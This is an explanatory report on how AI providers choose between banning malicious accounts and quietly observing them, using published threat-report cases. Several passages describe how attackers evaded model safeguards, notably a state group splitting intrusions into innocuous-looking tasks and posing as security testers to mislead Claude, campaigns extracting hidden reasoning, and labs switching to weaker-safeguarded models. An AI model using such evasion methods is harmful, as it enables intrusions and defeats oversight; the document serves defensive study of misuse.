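# Banning or quietly observing malicious accounts: how AI providers choose

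## What can an AI provider do when it finds a malicious account?

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to their AI models to the public. People use the models through a website, an app or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. Some of these users are spies, fraudsters or propagandists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases involving suspected state hacking groups, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and a studio that ran a network of deceptive dating apps. Security specialists call the person, group or agency behind such activity a threat actor.

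A provider that finds a threat actor among its customers can ban the actor, which means closing the account and usually every other account the provider can link to the same actor. It can also quietly observe the actor by leaving the account open for a while, without warning, to learn from what the actor does next. Observation may reveal who the actor is and what they plan, but the actor can keep using the model in the meantime. There are also several partial restrictions between these two options.

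### From the first flag to the decision

Suppose someone buys an ordinary monthly subscription and, over two weeks, asks the model to build a web page, translate some emails and tidy a list of names. None of this looks unusual. Then the user asks the model to make the page match the sign-in screen of a foreign ministry's email system, and an automated filter flags the conversation.

Such a filter is a classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, prompted or specially trained, that each check for one type of violation while the main conversation continues. Outsiders can also flag accounts. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account in Bangui that produced material for a Russian-aligned radio operation in the Central African Republic.

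In the invented case, the flag reaches a human analyst. Anthropic employs a team for this work, and its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the team's programme as a safety net for harms that its standard, large-scale detection misses. The analysts have tools that summarise large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns, which they need because a capable actor seldom puts the whole plan into one chat. Anthropic found, for example, that a weapons cell in Yemen split its work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Our analyst reads the two weeks of conversations together and sees that the page, the emails and the names are parts of one attempt to steal diplomats' passwords.

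The next step is attribution, which means working out which person, group or government is behind the account. The provider's confidence in the answer usually varies by degree. Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts monitoring Chinese dissidents belonged to one actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients. A provider can also ban an account without knowing who is behind it, as Anthropic did with a user who drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon and whose organisation it could not name.

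The analyst also looks for other accounts that belong to the same actor, and finds four that connect through the same servers. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to trace the second cluster in the Chinese monitoring case. Linked accounts need careful review, though, because some may not be used for malicious work. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russia-based group that was building software for attack drones, and the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

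The analyst has now found five accounts and has a fair idea of their purpose, but doesn't know who runs them. The provider must choose whether to ban the accounts or quietly observe them, whereas before they stayed open because nobody there understood them. In practice, the point at which this choice begins is unclear, because an investigation takes time and the accounts keep working meanwhile. Outsiders can hardly tell a slow investigation from deliberate observation, since companies seldom publish the date of the first flag.

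### The options in order of severity

Quiet observation is the mildest option for the user, who notices nothing. The model's usual safeguards still apply, so some requests may fail, as they would for anyone.

The provider can also refuse or block individual requests. Either the model declines, or a classifier stops the answer. In OpenAI's products, the user may then see "This content can't be shown", and software that calls the API may receive an error code. OpenAI tells users that such notices come from automated systems and do not by themselves mean that it has found a violation. This presumably helps investigators, because users can't tell from a blocked request whether a person is reading their messages.

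Slowing or limiting the account goes further, because it affects requests that are harmless in themselves. After a high volume of risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models. The user sees a notice about the checks, waits longer, and may be offered a faster but less capable model. With an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the company sent suspicious traffic to a model with weaker hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also provides for seven-day suspensions, which can be appealed. If a business customer labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the suspect user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules, which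 reveals that it has noticed them.

A provider can make a user prove their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires individuals to present a physical government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and businesses must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can demand this when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. The user will notice the request but may not be able to tell what prompted it, because Anthropic also runs these checks routinely.

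A provider can also ban a single account. A banned Claude user can still log in, but sees an appeal form and options to delete the account or export its data. Anthropic may restrict those options depending on the violation. If Anthropic pauses an organisation, its members see that it is on hold and can request a review.

The most severe step is to ban the whole linked network at once. When Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the actor. In one Iranian surveillance case, that was 16 accounts. The actor also learns from the simultaneous closures that the provider had connected the accounts. In the invented case, banning only the flagged account would leave four others working and warn their owner, which is a reason to finish linking the accounts first.

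### Reading the past and watching the future

A provider that stores conversations can read them even after it bans the account. This is called look-back review, and it lets the provider learn from those conversations without leaving the account open, although people often cite their value as a reason to keep it open.

How far back a provider can investigate an account depends on the records it keeps. Anthropic keeps chats that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps its API monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Such records can support broad searches. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it connected with institutions of hostile states and identified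 about 35 separate research projects, most of them normal civilian work.

If the provider in the invented case bans all five accounts this afternoon, the analyst can still spend the coming weeks studying the fake page, the emails and the list of names. The investigation loses only what the user would have typed after that, such as the next target or a careless remark that gives away an employer. Quiet observation is therefore useful only for what that future activity would add to the stored record. If an actor has revealed a lot already, that is a reason to keep good records, but it supports watching only to the extent that it makes further revelations likely.

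Records expire, so those from the early weeks of a long operation may be gone before the account is first flagged. Neither banning the account nor observing it can recover them.

### Customers without records, accounts without a known user

These options assume that the provider keeps the conversations and that each account represents one actor. The first assumption fails under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. It is mainly businesses with confidential data that want this. The provider then cannot review past conversations. Observation also loses most of its value, because automated checks can judge each request as it passes but analysts cannot compare a month of requests. The most serious operations are hard to detect without that comparison. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state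 espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

For this reason, Anthropic has since June 9, 2026 required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable class of models, on every platform that offers them. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can do so when, for example, an automated system has flagged the content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Many regulated businesses objected to retention, and Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible customers use some of these models without it for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the intended replacement, which lets the customer hold the monitoring data in its own cloud storage and sends the alerts to the customer's staff. This system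 should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, but much less well if the customer is malicious.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that automatically analyses related conversations and gives the company only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can decide to ban an account based on that information, but its analysts cannot follow what the actor is doing. The company also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing first, so a customer who is the suspect learns of the withdrawal. If the suspect is only one of the customer's users, the notice may never reach them.

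Proxy resellers undermine the other assumption. They sell access to AI models through accounts they control, often to people in countries the provider does not serve, and the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the real user. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A provider could keep watching that customer only by leaving the relay open to all the others. Banning the relay would cut off every customer without identifying any of them. Anthropic tries to attribute traffic from such networks to an organisation and act against the whole organisation, instead of banning accounts one by one.

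The two problems can also occur together. One platform sent its traffic through American servers to get around Anthropic's regional blocks and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. It served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions.

### Routine bans and the cases with a real choice

Providers ban most accounts without considering whether to watch them instead. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is too many for analysts to review individually, so software must decide nearly all of them. Many of these bans had nothing to do with spies or criminal gangs, and were for reasons such as breaching the terms of service or using the service from unsupported countries. Anthropic's September 2026 report, by contrast, contains a few dozen case studies,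 which the company chose as the most notable of about nine months. The number of cases in which someone could seriously have considered watching is somewhere between these figures, probably far closer to the dozens than to the millions.

Routine enforcement can also shut down an account before an investigator decides whether to ban or observe it. Most accounts in the dating-app network belonged to proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its general systems against account abuse often shut such accounts down. A provider that wanted to watch one would presumably have to exempt it from those systems, which is a more deliberate act than not banning it.

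The figures on appeals give some idea of how often suspicion is wrong. The table compares the latest half-year with the previous two, which Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2025) reported in earlier editions of the same page. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% |
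| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold from the second period to the third, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Faster automated enforcement may have banned more innocent people, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse decisions, but the totals aren't enough to tell which. The 42,000 reversals are fewer than four per thousand bans. That ratio is a poor estimate of the error rate because some people Anthropic wrongly banned will not have appealed, and operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

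Every option burdens people who are wrongly suspected. OpenAI concedes that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and a suspension can then shut out a whole company because of one user. With an identity check, an innocent person is asked for a passport. Under quiet observation, strangers keep reading an innocent person's conversations, and that person cannot appeal without knowing about the suspicion.

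Stolen credentials make such mistakes more likely. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only API keys he had stolen from Anthropic's customers. Software uses these keys as passwords to identify itself to a provider, so the attacks appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners, and he mixed his traffic with theirs. Banning such an account cuts off the victim as well as the thief, while observing it exposes the victim's own requests to analysts and lets the thief continue at the victim's expense.

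## What do published threat reports say about when accounts were banned?

Companies' threat reports seldom give both the date the company recognised an account as malicious and the date it banned the account. A reader would need both to work out how often providers choose quiet observation. Most case studies describe at length what the actor asked the model to do, then end with a sentence saying the company banned the accounts.

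The table below covers twelve cases that companies published in 2025 and 2026. Three are from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), and one, an espionage campaign, is from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Five are from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described the dating apps and the weapons cell in Yemen. The other three are from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Where a company gave no date but its report limits what the date could be, the table shows that limit in brackets.

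| Case | Reported by | Detected | Banned | Stated reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean accounts for a fake job interview scheme | Anthropic | October 22, 2024 | At once, for two of four accounts | No interval |
| Data extortion against at least 17 organisations | Anthropic | June 2025 | Not stated (by August 2025) | Not stated |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Anthropic | Not stated | No ban mentioned | Not stated |
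| Chinese state espionage (GTG-1002) | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025 | One by one over the following ten days | Mapping the operation's severity and extent |
| French agency's network of about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | September 11, 2025 (first signs) | Not stated (December 2025 or later) | Not stated |
| Scam centre, probably in Cambodia | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated (by October 2025) | Not stated |
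| Chinese hacking group UNC795 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Not stated | Not stated (by February 2026) | Not stated |
| Network of deceptive dating apps | Anthropic | Not stated (activity measured in April 2026) | Not stated (by August 2026) | Not stated |
| Covert platform for virologists | Anthropic | May 2026 | May 2026 | Further investigation |
| Researcher working on bird flu | Anthropic | May 2026 | Not stated (by August 2026) | Not stated |
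| Commercial surveillance of Iranian and Gulf users | Anthropic | Not stated | June 2026 | Not stated |
| Chinese campaign against US data centres | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated (by June 2026) | Not stated |

Only three of the twelve cases have a date for both events, and the shortest interval between them was zero. In that case, a North Korean group that targets software developers with fake job interviews created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before they had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. Nobody needed to investigate, because the accounts used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already tied to the group.

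The virologists' platform is a better example of accounts staying open during an investigation. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, along with every other exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military institute, and banned all the associated accounts when the investigation ended, also in May. The ban came between less than a day and about 30 days after the block, and for some of that time Anthropic presumably knew the account was suspect. Blocking the requests made the wait less risky. The operator returned within days, and Anthropic described weeks of later activity without stating whether analysts recognised it at the time.

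The much longer gap suggested by the dates for the French agency is probably misleading. Anthropic wrote that it detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so at least eleven weeks would separate the first signs from the ban. However, those signs were on public websites, and someone still had to connect the sites to a Claude account, so Anthropic may have learned of the account later. September 11 may also be the day the articles appeared rather than the day Anthropic noticed the pattern.

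In the Vietnamese case, a Chinese group used Claude over a nine-month campaign and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Anthropic wrote that "after extensive analysis" it added monitoring and shared intelligence with authorities, but it did not mention a ban. It seems unlikely that Anthropic was still watching the group when it published the report, because publication would have warned the group, though the wording allows that reading. The extra monitoring was probably the new detection systems that Anthropic mentions in the same passage. Anthropic's silence about a ban is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the report's short accounts of a malware developer, a stolen-card shop and a romance-scam bot don't mention bans either.

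### Ten days in September 2025

The most explicit timeline is for the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model operate other programs.

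A human operator chose a target. The system then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

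The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity led to its detection in mid-September 2025.

Anthropic opened an investigation immediately. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts "as they were identified", notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. The investigators used Claude to help analyse the enormous amount of data.

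Anthropic's report does not give the number of accounts, the dates of the first and last bans, or the date the campaign began. Near the end, Anthropic summarises its response differently, writing that it banned the relevant accounts "upon discovering this attack", which on its own suggests a single, immediate ban. The two versions are compatible if the company discovered the accounts one at a time. Most of the other cases in the table have only a closing sentence of this kind, so any of them could also have involved bans spread over a similar ten-day period.

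### Why rolling bans are not plainly quiet observation

Anthropic used rolling enforcement in this case, closing each account when investigators found it and continuing to look for the rest. Some accounts stay open during such an investigation because the provider doesn't yet know about them.

Suppose an actor has six accounts. The provider detects the operation and identifies two of them on day 0, two more on day 4, and the last two on day 10. If it bans each pair on the day it identifies them, the accounts stay open for 28 account-days after detection (two accounts for four days and two for ten). This isn't quiet observation, because the provider never knowingly left an account open. If it instead waits and bans all six on day 10, the total is 60 account-days, and for 32 of those the provider had already identified the account.

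The relevant measure is therefore the time between identifying each account and banning it, added up over all the accounts. Anthropic's ten days run from when it detected the operation to the end of its main response. It could have watched any one account for at most ten days in that period, but it may have banned each account almost as soon as it identified it.

Anthropic's other actions also make it less likely that it was deliberately leaving accounts open to watch the group. The first bans would have warned the group that someone had noticed it, so a provider that mainly wanted to see what the group did next would have delayed them. Anthropic was also notifying victims, who could then shut the attackers out of their networks.

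Some doubt remains because "identified" could mean either suspected or confirmed. An analyst may suspect on day 2 that an account belongs to the group but become sure only on day 6. Anthropic was gathering intelligence for the authorities throughout, and some of it may have come from accounts its analysts were still unsure about. Those four days count as observation if the analyst delayed the ban to see what the user would do next, but not if the analyst needed more evidence.

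### Criticism of the ten days, and Congress

An account that stayed active until the tenth day could have repeated the steps of this attack many times. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness, break in and begin exploring the network. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort a company's database. Anthropic has not stated how many of the successful intrusions, if any, happened after detection. The bans could not reverse the intrusions that came before detection, since the group appears to have passed its access to other teams.

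Even so, the ten days seem to have drawn little public criticism. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported doubts about Anthropic's claim that AI had largely automated the attack, not about how quickly the company closed the accounts.

On November 26, 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking for testimony about the case. The letter describes the bans, the notifications and the contact with authorities as a "ten-day response period" and does not criticize its length. It also mentions several successful compromises "before the activity was disrupted", which could mean that they happened before detection or during the ten days.

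Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was the company's witness at the December 17 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025). In his disclosure form, Graham (2025) referred to a campaign that Anthropic "detected & disrupted", but he didn't mention the time between detection and disruption. Anthropic explained in its own report that it was mapping the severity and full extent of the operation. That is a good reason for an investigation to last ten days, but it would justify leaving a known account open only if that account was helping investigators find the others.

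### Dates of activity are not dates of detection

Some case studies include precise timings, which investigators could have noted while watching live or taken from timestamped conversations in a look-back review even a month later. After the weapons cell in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, its members returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. In another case, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

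Google's cases have the same limitation. A group called UNC6418 used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. UNC795, the Chinese group in the table, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the order of these events, but not when it first understood who was using the model. It may have recognised UNC6418's searches before the phishing began, or only after investigators traced the phishing back to them.

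A report's measurement period also doesn't show how long the provider left individual accounts alone. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas on the dating apps over two weeks in April 2026. It also attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was training its own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. During the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic moved to a second pool.

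One OpenAI case comes closer to showing that a company knew of an operation while its accounts were still working. The scam centre in the table used ChatGPT to write text messages inviting Americans to join WhatsApp investment groups, and an OpenAI investigator received one. In the groups, an "investment expert" chatted with several eager investors, all invented by the scammers. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages blaming a competitor for false reports, and the investigator received one of those too.

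If the scammers wrote the excuse with ChatGPT, as OpenAI's account suggests, at least one of their accounts still worked after an investigator had seen the scam firsthand. OpenAI may have left it open deliberately, but it's just as possible that the investigator had the text message and had not yet identified the ChatGPT accounts behind it. Only the date on which OpenAI linked the accounts to the scam could settle the question.

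### The companies' standard wording

Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the online summary of OpenAI's October report, that when activity violates the company's policies, "we ban accounts and, where appropriate, share insights with partners." "Where appropriate" applies only to the sharing, so the ban is unconditional, but the sentence includes no deadline for it.

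According to the full report, much of what threat actors ask for could be innocent, such as translating a text, changing some code or creating a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. A pattern takes time to develop, so some time may have to pass before a ban, but the company does not state how long it will wait. The three cyber cases all end in almost the same way, with OpenAI disabling all the accounts and sharing indicators, which are technical traces such as web domains that help others recognise the actor.

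OpenAI's June 2026 report also omits the dates when the company found and banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts about American data centres, technology policy and tariffs. The report briefly mentions an earlier case, also without a date, in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister.

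In its 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that once it identifies an influence operation, it bans the accounts and attributes the activity to the organisation behind it. For the proxy networks used in distillation, attribution comes first, and Anthropic bans the accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. It detected one such campaign, by the Chinese lab MiniMax, while the campaign was still running.

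One stated reason for leaving a suspicious account open for a while is to identify who is behind it first, so that the eventual ban is more complete. This differs from wanting to see what the user does next, but the two are hard to separate in practice because new traffic may reveal the organisation behind the account.

Google's wording is the most uniform. In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the same sentence eight times, about seven groups, to say that Google had taken action "by disabling the assets associated with this activity." The assets include projects on Google's developer services as well as accounts. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then used the findings to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini itself, so that the model would refuse similar requests. This gives Google another use for what it learns about an actor, but the work requires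 only recorded prompts.

Google reported that its systems recognised a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and protected that reasoning in real time. This was a partial restriction, and Google did not say whether or when it closed the accounts.

Similar language goes back at least to February 2024, when OpenAI began its public threat reporting and Microsoft published principles for dealing with state hackers and criminal groups that used its AI services. Microsoft promised that when it detected such use, it would take appropriate action, such as disabling accounts, ending services or limiting access. It would also notify other AI providers, cooperate with others affected and be open about what it had done. The principles set no time limit for acting and allowed Microsoft to choose a measure short of a ban.

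None of the later reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google includes a usual or maximum time between recognising an actor and banning it. A company could therefore watch an account for an hour or for three months before banning it and describe both cases in the same words.

### Why watched accounts are missing from the reports

Published threat reports cover only some cases. OpenAI said that its study of users linked to the Chinese government drew on "a selection of our disruptions", and Anthropic warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Both companies described operations they had already acted against. Reports normally leave out accounts that a company is still watching, because a case study could alert the user.

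Reporting only finished cases makes observation look rarer than it is, even if a company publishes all of them. Suppose a provider detects one operation a week, bans every second one immediately, and watches the others for six months before banning them. After a year it has banned 26 operations immediately and chosen to watch another 26, but only the 13 watched operations from the first half of the year have ended. Observation would therefore account for 13 of the 39 published cases, or a third, although the provider chose it half the time. A report published after six months would contain almost no cases of observation.

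The 13 finished cases would also be hard to recognise. The provider has banned those accounts too by the time it publishes, and its standard closing sentence is equally true of them and of accounts it banned immediately. A reader could tell them apart only if the provider had included the date it identified each account.

Companies also choose which finished cases to publish, and this could make watching look either rarer or more common than it is. A company has little reason to publicise a case in which it watched an account for weeks while the user harmed someone, or watched an innocent customer. Police or intelligence agencies may also ask it to keep a case quiet. On the other hand, watching an account for a long time could produce a detailed story about a named organisation, which makes for a notable report. An account banned within minutes leaves much less to write about. Watched accounts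 could therefore be overrepresented among published cases, even though they are missing from the record while the watching goes on.

Few published reports openly describe a company observing a malicious account, but this is weak evidence that companies rarely do it. To tell how often they do, outsiders would need to know when companies identified and banned the accounts in every case, including unpublished ones, and how many known malicious accounts are still open.

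## What can a provider learn by leaving an account open?

Companies describe learning roughly five kinds of information from active malicious accounts: other accounts belonging to the same actor, the organisation behind them, targets and victims, plans, and reactions to new safeguards. For each kind, the test is whether the provider could have learned the same information by banning the account promptly and then reviewing past activity.

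### What continued access adds

Old records are often enough to link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts used by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, that had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A review of old records can find such matches among existing accounts, but it can't find accounts the actor hasn't opened yet. A ban can also reveal links. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which was good evidence that one customer was using both. Anthropic also found that some of these accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

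Identifying the organisation behind an account can take longer, and an actor who keeps talking may get careless. Anthropic reports that three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and location-hiding software to reach Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Look-back review finds such a remark if the user has already made it. If not, the provider has to guess whether leaving the account open another month would produce one. Often the provider doesn't need a remark, because it may already have the request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Anthropic used this metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

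Stored requests can identify targets and victims as well as live ones can, but the provider may read them too late to help anyone. A Chinese group called Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not see that research lead directly to attacks, but Temp.HEX soon included similar Pakistani targets in a campaign. An analyst who read the requests promptly could have warned people whether or not the account was still open. To learn of targets the actor had not yet chosen, however, the provider would have to leave the account open. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A provider that banned him on the first day would have known only the first few names, though the ban might also have spared some of the other companies.

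A user's plans can become clearer late in a project. A researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and took it through 12 versions. According to Anthropic, the researcher changed the default scenario partway through to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. If Anthropic had banned the account before then, a review of its past activity would have missed this change. The change made the software's purpose clearer, but Anthropic didn't need it to justify a ban because the software already broke its rules on weapons. Anthropic does not say whether its analysts were following the project at the time or learned of the change afterwards.

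A provider that leaves an account open can see how the actor reacts to new safeguards, which records stored before the change cannot show. The Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to its older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic learned that Fable's safeguards worked and that Opus 4.6 needed attention.

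Even here, the provider may not need to leave a known account open. Undiscovered accounts will also encounter the new safeguard, and the provider's own staff can try to break it. For existing safeguards, look-back review is usually enough. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's private reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic could have learned which techniques worked from the records of the test alone.

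### MiniMax switches to a new model

MiniMax's distillation campaign is the best example of what a provider can learn only while traffic continues. The campaign produced over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs in February 2026. MiniMax mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at using software tools and carrying out long programming tasks with little supervision. Anthropic identified the lab from request metadata and technical infrastructure, then checked the activity's timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

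Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The switch showed that MiniMax wanted the newest abilities and could reorganise a very large operation in a day. A provider could reasonably conclude that it needs defences against distillation ready when it launches a model, because a week later would be too late. The switch may also have helped Anthropic link accounts, since accounts that all change models at the same hour probably have the same operator. Anthropic does not say that it used the switch this way.

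If Anthropic had banned every account before the new model came out, its records would not show the switch to it. If Anthropic first noticed the campaign after the switch, a review of past activity would have revealed everything. Anthropic gives no dates for the detection, the switch or the bans, so it is unknown whether the detection came before the switch.

Anthropic writes that early detection gave it "unprecedented visibility" into MiniMax's campaign, from the collection of data to the launch of the resulting model. Anthropic may have watched the accounts for some time, though it could have followed the launch without them because MiniMax released the model publicly. Anthropic doesn't say that it deliberately delayed a ban to keep watching.

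### A status report on the campaign against Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in China's Inner Mongolia region. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the plan's six elements, which included spreading negative comments about her, accusing her of far-right leanings and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user paused.

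At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead, apparently without OpenAI's models, and the report followed five of the six elements in the original plan. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the operators had probably used Chinese models running on their own computers.

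The status report also listed hashtags the campaign had launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found small numbers of matching posts from late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. Hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four. The hashtag also led to an X account that had earlier insulted a well-known Chinese dissident, which connected the Takaichi campaign to older harassment.

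If OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the refusal, it would have known about the plan but would not have seen the status report. Without that report, it would have had no hashtag to search for and probably no evidence that the campaign took place. Leaving the account open was therefore valuable, and the additional help ChatGPT gave was mostly editing.

That still doesn't show that OpenAI was observing the account, because a model can refuse a request without any employee learning of it. If investigators first noticed the account in November, a look-back review would have turned up the plan, the refusal and the status report. OpenAI was checking related posts by late November, but it gives no date for the detection or the ban. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, that OpenAI banned the user after discovering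 the activity, but did not say how long after. As with MiniMax, the company does not say that it deliberately delayed a ban.

Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the allegations groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

### Attribution before bans on proxy accounts

In September 2026, Anthropic stated a policy of attributing suspicious traffic to an organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually". This implies that some accounts stay open after Anthropic has begun to suspect them. The policy is the closest Anthropic comes to publishing a reason for delaying bans.

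Banning accounts in batches can set a reseller back more than banning them one at a time, because resellers replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic describes networks that replace each account it bans, and one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Suppose a reseller has 5,000 accounts and can open 100 new ones a day, and the provider identifies 100 of its accounts a day. If the provider bans each account immediately, the reseller still has 5,000 after 20 days. If the provider waits and bans 2,000 together on day 20, the reseller drops to 3,000 and needs another 20 days to recover.

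The provider loses nothing by waiting in this example, because daily bans would not have shrunk the network. But if the reseller could open only 50 accounts a day, daily bans would have cut the network to 4,000 by day 20, and the provider would forgo that reduction while it waited. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how fast the reseller can replace accounts, a rate Anthropic has not published.

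Attribution can also expose accounts that a search for proxies would miss. In the deceptive dating app case, Anthropic banned both the studio's many throwaway accounts and accounts that its employees held directly. A provider can look for employees' accounts more easily once it knows which company they work for.

Anthropic does not describe any delay as a way to learn what a lab will do next. Its policy also concerns proxy networks and distillation, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a hacker who is breaking into a hospital.

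It is less clear how much of this attribution needs live accounts. Anthropic identified the three labs in its February report through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A provider could find much of this evidence in stored records. Live traffic probably matters more when a network mixes a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers, because the provider may need to see more of both to separate them.

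### What providers see that governments don't

Anthropic argues that AI providers will continue to see real-world threats that even governments and intergovernmental organisations cannot. Investigators have traditionally pieced together secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a provider may see engineers writing the guidance software. A social media company usually discovers an influence operation once the posts are circulating, but the people running it may have planned it with an AI model weeks earlier.

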